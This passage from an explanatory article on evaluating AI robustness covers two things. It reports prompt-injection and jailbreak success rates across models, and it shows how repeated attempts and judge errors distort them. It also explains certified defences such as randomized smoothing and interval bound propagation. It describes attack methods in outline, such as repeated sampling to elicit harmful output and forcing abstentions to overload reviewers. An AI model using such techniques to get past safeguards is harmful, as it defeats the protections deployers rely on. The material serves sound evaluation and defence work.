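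Gray Swan has since published a comparison of newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model is therefore very important for anyone building an agent.

The setting and the added safeguards can matter as much as the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In computer use, it failed 78.6% of the time without safeguards and still failed 57.1% of the time with them. Claude Opus 5 failed 3.7% of the time as a browser agent without added safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic's software protected it. That result applies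 to the model and safeguards together, so a company that uses the model without those safeguards can't rely on the result. Even with them, if the scenarios were a random sample, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

Some developers don't publish enough for such comparisons. In a review around the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single prompt-injection score for GPT-5.5, with no results for repeated attempts, and that Google gave no score for Gemini 3.

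A tester may also ask how reliably one attack works. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to work more than once. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. If a single leak would be serious, the relevant figure for a deployer is 75%.

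### How the judge's errors change the score

A judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

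| | Harmful responses recognised | Harmless responses flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse, although the two are equally vulnerable. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

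The judge in the MLCommons benchmark makes many mistakes. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled a first sample of 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled each of the others.

These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe systems. The measured rate under attack was 18.65%, and even the most successful category of attack reached only 35.7%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most in the benchmark, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct its scores.

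Subtracting the plain result from the attacked one doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, the formula gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true gap}$$

With the error rates from the labelled sample, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 9.1 points. In practice, the judge is probably less accurate on responses to attacks, which Maple and colleagues found harder to assess. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of a safe system's responses to plain requests and 15% of its responses to altered ones, the system appears to have a resilience gap of 10 points, even though every response was safe.

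Maple and colleagues argue that grading systems against a common reference offsets some of this error, but they acknowledge that it may vary between systems and attacks. A better check is to have people label a sample of each system's responses, with and without attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand, because automated judges can also be fooled.

### When are two success rates comparable?

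Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons often don't meet one or both of these conditions.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B. It generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and selected the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one response with the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful one, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the new method is better.

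Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone produces harmful responses. They gave the smaller Llama 2 7B 160 requests without any jailbreak and generated 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies did not use identical judges, but a researcher who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it beats repeating the request without it.

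The requests can also be unsuitable. Those 160 came from the earlier study, which had presented them as violations of AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Counting an answer to a harmless question as a successful attack is a mistake, like marking a classifier wrong when the alteration has changed the correct label.

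GPT-5.6 Sol had very different failure rates in two prompt injection tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model failed on 0.05% of attempts by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In Anthropic's comparison, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The lower figure covers single attempts with direct prompt injections, while the higher one covers repeated attempts with instructions hidden in other content. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so the 0.05% may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker. Both figures can be correct, but the 20.0% is more relevant to a company whose agent reads web pages.

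## What evidence supports a stronger claim?

The strongest evidence of robustness is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget can change a correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have such a proof. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy and, unlike accuracy under attack, doesn't fall when someone invents a better attack.

Proofs often take a lot of computing, and each one covers only certain kinds of change. Attacks and monitoring after release can therefore reveal failures that a proof doesn't cover.

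### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a voting system and proves how far an image can change before the vote does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure for one image:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and run the classifier on them. Note the most common label, for example "cat".
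2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the classifier labels "cat".
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit, p, on the true probability of "cat" under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower limit p is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is

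$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)=0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$$

No change with an L2 norm below 0.58 can alter the majority answer unless the sample was misleading, which has a probability of at most 0.1%.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most "cat" votes from that move, among all those that label at least 99% of the original cloud "cat". The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, δ. Its probability of "cat" after the move is

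$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this probability falls from 99% to 91% after a change of 0.25, to 63% after 0.50, and to 50% at 0.58. Every other classifier keeps at least as many "cat" votes.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever the boundary's shape.

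### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier. A few wrong answers can't change the result of the vote, so the guarantee can hold even though the classifier may still misclassify an image only 0.01 away from the clean one. A company that certifies the voting system but releases the original classifier to save computing time has no guarantee for the model it releases.

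An ordinary noise test also doesn't provide the probability used in the formula, because its score is an average over many images. Smoothing calculates a separate radius for each image, so it requires many noisy copies of each one.

The number of copies limits that radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, and with a σ of 0.25 the radius is 0.95. A million copies would raise this maximum only to 1.09.

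A voting system can use far fewer copies for everyday predictions, but it then abstains more often. In an ImageNet test, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also bring the vote close to a tie with a change just inside the certified radius, so that the system abstains. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent an attacker from overloading human reviewers with undecided images.

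Developers can also calculate a radius for each image a deployed model receives. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, if an attacker has changed the image by less than the radius, the original is also within that radius, so both versions get the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the correct label. Certified accuracy counts only test images whose certified answer is correct.

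### Formal verification with interval bounds

Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its outputs. One of the simplest methods, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with the range of values it could take.

Consider a network that classifies images of two pixels, a and b. It has two neurons, each of which calculates a sum or difference and replaces a negative result with zero:

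$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a-b)$$

The correct label leads the wrong one by h₁ − h₂ − 0.45. For the image (0.60, 0.40), the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so the lead is 0.35. The verifier finds the lowest value of h₁ and the highest value of h₂ within the L∞ budget, and uses them to calculate a lower limit on the lead:

| Budget | Range of a | Range of b | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower limit on the lead | True lowest lead |
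|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

At a budget of 0.05, the lower limit is above zero, which proves that no allowed change causes an error. At 0.10, the proof fails although the image is safe. This happens because the lower limit combines the smallest h₁, which requires a dark first pixel, with the largest h₂, which requires a bright one, and no real image has both.

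Splitting the problem removes some of this slack. If the verifier handles values of a from 0.50 to 0.60 separately from values from 0.60 to 0.70, the lower limit is 0.05 in each half, which proves the image is safe. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce a billion.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which calculate exact limits but can take exponentially long, from incomplete ones, which are faster but may fail to prove that a safe input is safe. Modern verifiers usually combine both approaches.

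Interval ranges tend to widen with every layer, so a large network with ordinary or adversarial training is hard to verify. Developers can include these ranges in training, which keeps them narrow but often lowers clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues combine the ranges with the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. In a like-for-like comparison, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher with this method than with copying the teacher's internal features.

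A different approach is to build a network whose scores can't change quickly. CLEVER, the attack-free score, divides the correct label's lead by an estimate of the network's steepest slope. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a guaranteed limit on the slope into every layer, so the same division gives a proof instead of an estimate. The limit for the whole network is the product of its layers' limits, so 32 layers that could each double a change would give a useless limit of about four billion. Each layer in *LipNeXt* has a limit of one, so the product is also one.

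### Certified results beside clean accuracy

Smoothing needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy inputs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) therefore use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. The method uses similar components to diffusion-based purification, whose accuracy fell sharply under properly designed attacks. But its guarantee follows from the vote count alone, so it holds whether or not the diffusion model removes an attacker's changes.

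The table gives certified accuracy for L2 changes, with the clean accuracy of the same system:

| System | Dataset | L2 distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% | 72% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 81.5% | 35.5% | 44% |
| | ImageNet | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 86% |
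| | ImageNet | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 70% |
| | ImageNet | 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 22% |
| Limited slope (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 88% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 60% |
| | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 72% |
| | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

These distances are small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, an L2 change of 0.5 moves each colour value by a third of one brightness step. A change of 1.0 is enough to move a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

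Certified accuracy is also well below the best results under attack. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, Bunzel lists a model with 95.5% clean accuracy and 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the certified accuracy in the table is 65.5%. This 22-point gap is between different models. The attacked model may have errors that nobody has found, or the certified system may be less robust or harder to prove safe.

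Carlini and colleagues report the best of three noise levels at each distance, so their smoothing results come from more than one system, whereas a deployer has to choose a single noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) tested the diffusion method on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning the classifier. With a σ of 0.25, it certified 57.0% of images at a distance of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With a σ of 1.0, it certified 19.3% at a distance of 1.0, but its clean accuracy was only 48.0%.

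Sun and colleagues add a second voting system that picks the noise level for each image. Both votes must be certified, and the final radius is the smaller of their two certified radii. On ImageNet, this system scored slightly below one with a fixed noise level (σ) of 0.5 at every reported distance up to 1.5. But at 2.0, it certified 17.0% of images, while the fixed system certified none.

Claims of a new record also need checking, because a paper's comparison can leave out better results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.75, ahead of every method in its comparison. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported 48.7% at that distance and listed another method at 52.4%.

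### What a proof costs

Certifying an image by smoothing usually takes thousands of runs of the classifier. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 set would take that card about 42 hours. The diffusion method processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second on a faster card, so a certificate took about two minutes and the full test set would take two weeks.

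The limited-slope network of Hu and colleagues needs only one run per image. For a camera that must respond immediately, that speed may outweigh the network's lower certified accuracy. Other researchers have reduced the computation that sampling requires. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times as fast as the diffusion-based ones, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes certification on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer.

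Zargarbashi and colleagues save computing time by weakening the guarantee. They replace most of the sampling with a quick check calibrated on a separate set of images. On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.14, this cut the runs per image from 2,000 to 51, and the share of images approved fell from 70% to 56%. The check ensures that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved despite an attack that changes the answer.

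For the ten-class classifier, 5% of 1,000 images is 50, which could be half of all the cats. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular image or class. The guarantee also assumes that the images resemble the calibration set before anyone alters them. An attacker who picks the most vulnerable images breaks that assumption. This check therefore suits a service that wants a low average failure rate better than one that must stop a determined fraudster.

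### Which alterations the proofs cover

A proof says nothing about alterations outside its budget, and a generous L2 radius is little help against a sticker. Researchers have developed separate certificates for other changes:

- **Patches.** *CertMask* (2025) covers square patches on up to 3% of an ImageNet picture or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 one, wherever the attacker puts them.
- **Geometric changes.** *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) covers alterations such as rotation and scaling. For one CIFAR-10 network with 74% clean accuracy, finer calculations raised the certified share under rotation from 6% to 23%. Making them ten times finer again took ten times as long and added nothing.
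- **Changes to training data.** *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to attackers who change the labels in a training set.

For the road-sign camera, a patch certificate would be much closer to the real threat than an L2 certificate. It would still not cover fog, unusual viewing angles or any sticker larger than the certified size.

### Proofs, attacks and monitoring compared

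| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main assumptions | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No change within the budget alters these answers (for smoothing, with a stated confidence) | The budget preserves the right answer, and the deployed system matches the certified one | From one run per image to 100,000 or more | Real changes fall outside the budget, or many safe images remain unproved |
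| Standard attack ensemble | These attacks found errors on a stated share of images | The attacks work properly on this kind of model | Thousands of runs per image | Masked gradients or an unusual defence hide errors |
| Adaptive evaluation | Skilled attackers with stated access, time and computing power found no more errors than these | The attackers understood the defence and tried hard enough | Days or weeks of expert work, plus computing | A later attacker has a better idea or more resources |
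| Monitoring after release | Errors occurred at about this rate among the cases checked | Checkers can recognise errors, and their sample represents real use | Continuing human review | Rare attacks escape the sample, and harm occurs before anyone responds |

A standard ensemble of attacks is a sensible first test because it takes relatively little compute and can quickly disprove a claim. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack used up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image at the standard L2 budgets, less than a tenth of the 100,000 runs in Cohen and colleagues' procedure. If the attacks cause too many wrong answers, the developer can fix the model before running other tests.

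If the model survives, the next step depends on the threat. A proof is worth the effort when a budget describes the attacker well, as with stickers of limited size. No useful budget covers every email that might mislead an agent, so an adaptive evaluation is usually better evidence for that threat. The evaluation report should state how much effort went into the attacks, because "experts failed to break it" could mean they tried for an afternoon or for three months.

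Monitoring can reveal alterations that nobody thought to test, but it is a poor way to detect rare attacks. Suppose a company classifies 100,000 images a month, reviewers check a random 1% of them, and attackers cause errors on one image in 10,000. The reviewers would find one of these errors every ten months, on average. Checking complaints and suspicious cases as well would help, but those cases can't provide an unbiased error rate.

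### What an adequate report contains

A reader should be able to recalculate the headline score and judge which attackers or conditions it applies to. The table sets out what a report should include, and the result for the ten-class classifier where the worked examples provide one:

| Item | What to state | Ten-class classifier under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Counts before and after | Correct answers on clean and altered inputs, with the numbers broken and repaired | 950 and 855 of 1,000; 100 broken, 5 repaired |
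| Scores by class and alteration | Every class and alteration separately, including the worst | 85 or 86 of 100 in every class, if the losses are even |
| Accuracy curve | Accuracy at several strengths, with any certified accuracy on the same graph | Missing: one noise strength |
| Threat model | What an attacker knows, wants and may change, or the conditions that cause accidental changes | Grain from cheap cameras; no attacker |
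| Attack effort | Attacks, steps, restarts, queries, working time and the checks for a failed attack | None |
| Intervals | Sampling error for each main score | Retained accuracy of 88% to 92% |
| System tested | Model version, image processing, filters, abstentions and human review | The classifier alone |

Testers can easily neglect to describe the system they tested. If an app shrinks every photograph before classifying it, a limit on changes to the smaller image doesn't directly limit changes to the original file. Testers should either attack the whole app or state that the result covers only the classifier.

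### Rewriting a 90% claim

"Retains 90% accuracy under adversarial testing" would be a false description of the ten-class classifier, because its 90% came from random noise. The noise test supports this claim:

> The classifier correctly classified 950 of 1,000 test images before we added random noise of the stated strength and 855 afterwards, so it retained 90% of its accuracy (95% confidence interval: 88% to 92%). We did not test it against attacks.

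Now suppose the tester also runs the two attacks from the earlier example, which together broke 450 of the 950 correct answers. If both had full access to the model and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the developer could add:

> Accuracy on the same images was 50% under two white-box attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, so the classifier retained at most 53% of its clean accuracy. Stronger attacks may reduce this further. The appendix lists the attacks' steps, restarts and queries.

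A proof would support a different kind of sentence. Suppose the developer builds a voting system from the classifier, and smoothing certifies correct answers on 600 of the 1,000 images at an L2 distance of 0.5:

For 600 of 1,000 test images, the voting system's majority answer is correct and certified to stay the same under any L2 change smaller than 0.5. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificates do not cover the original classifier or other kinds of change.
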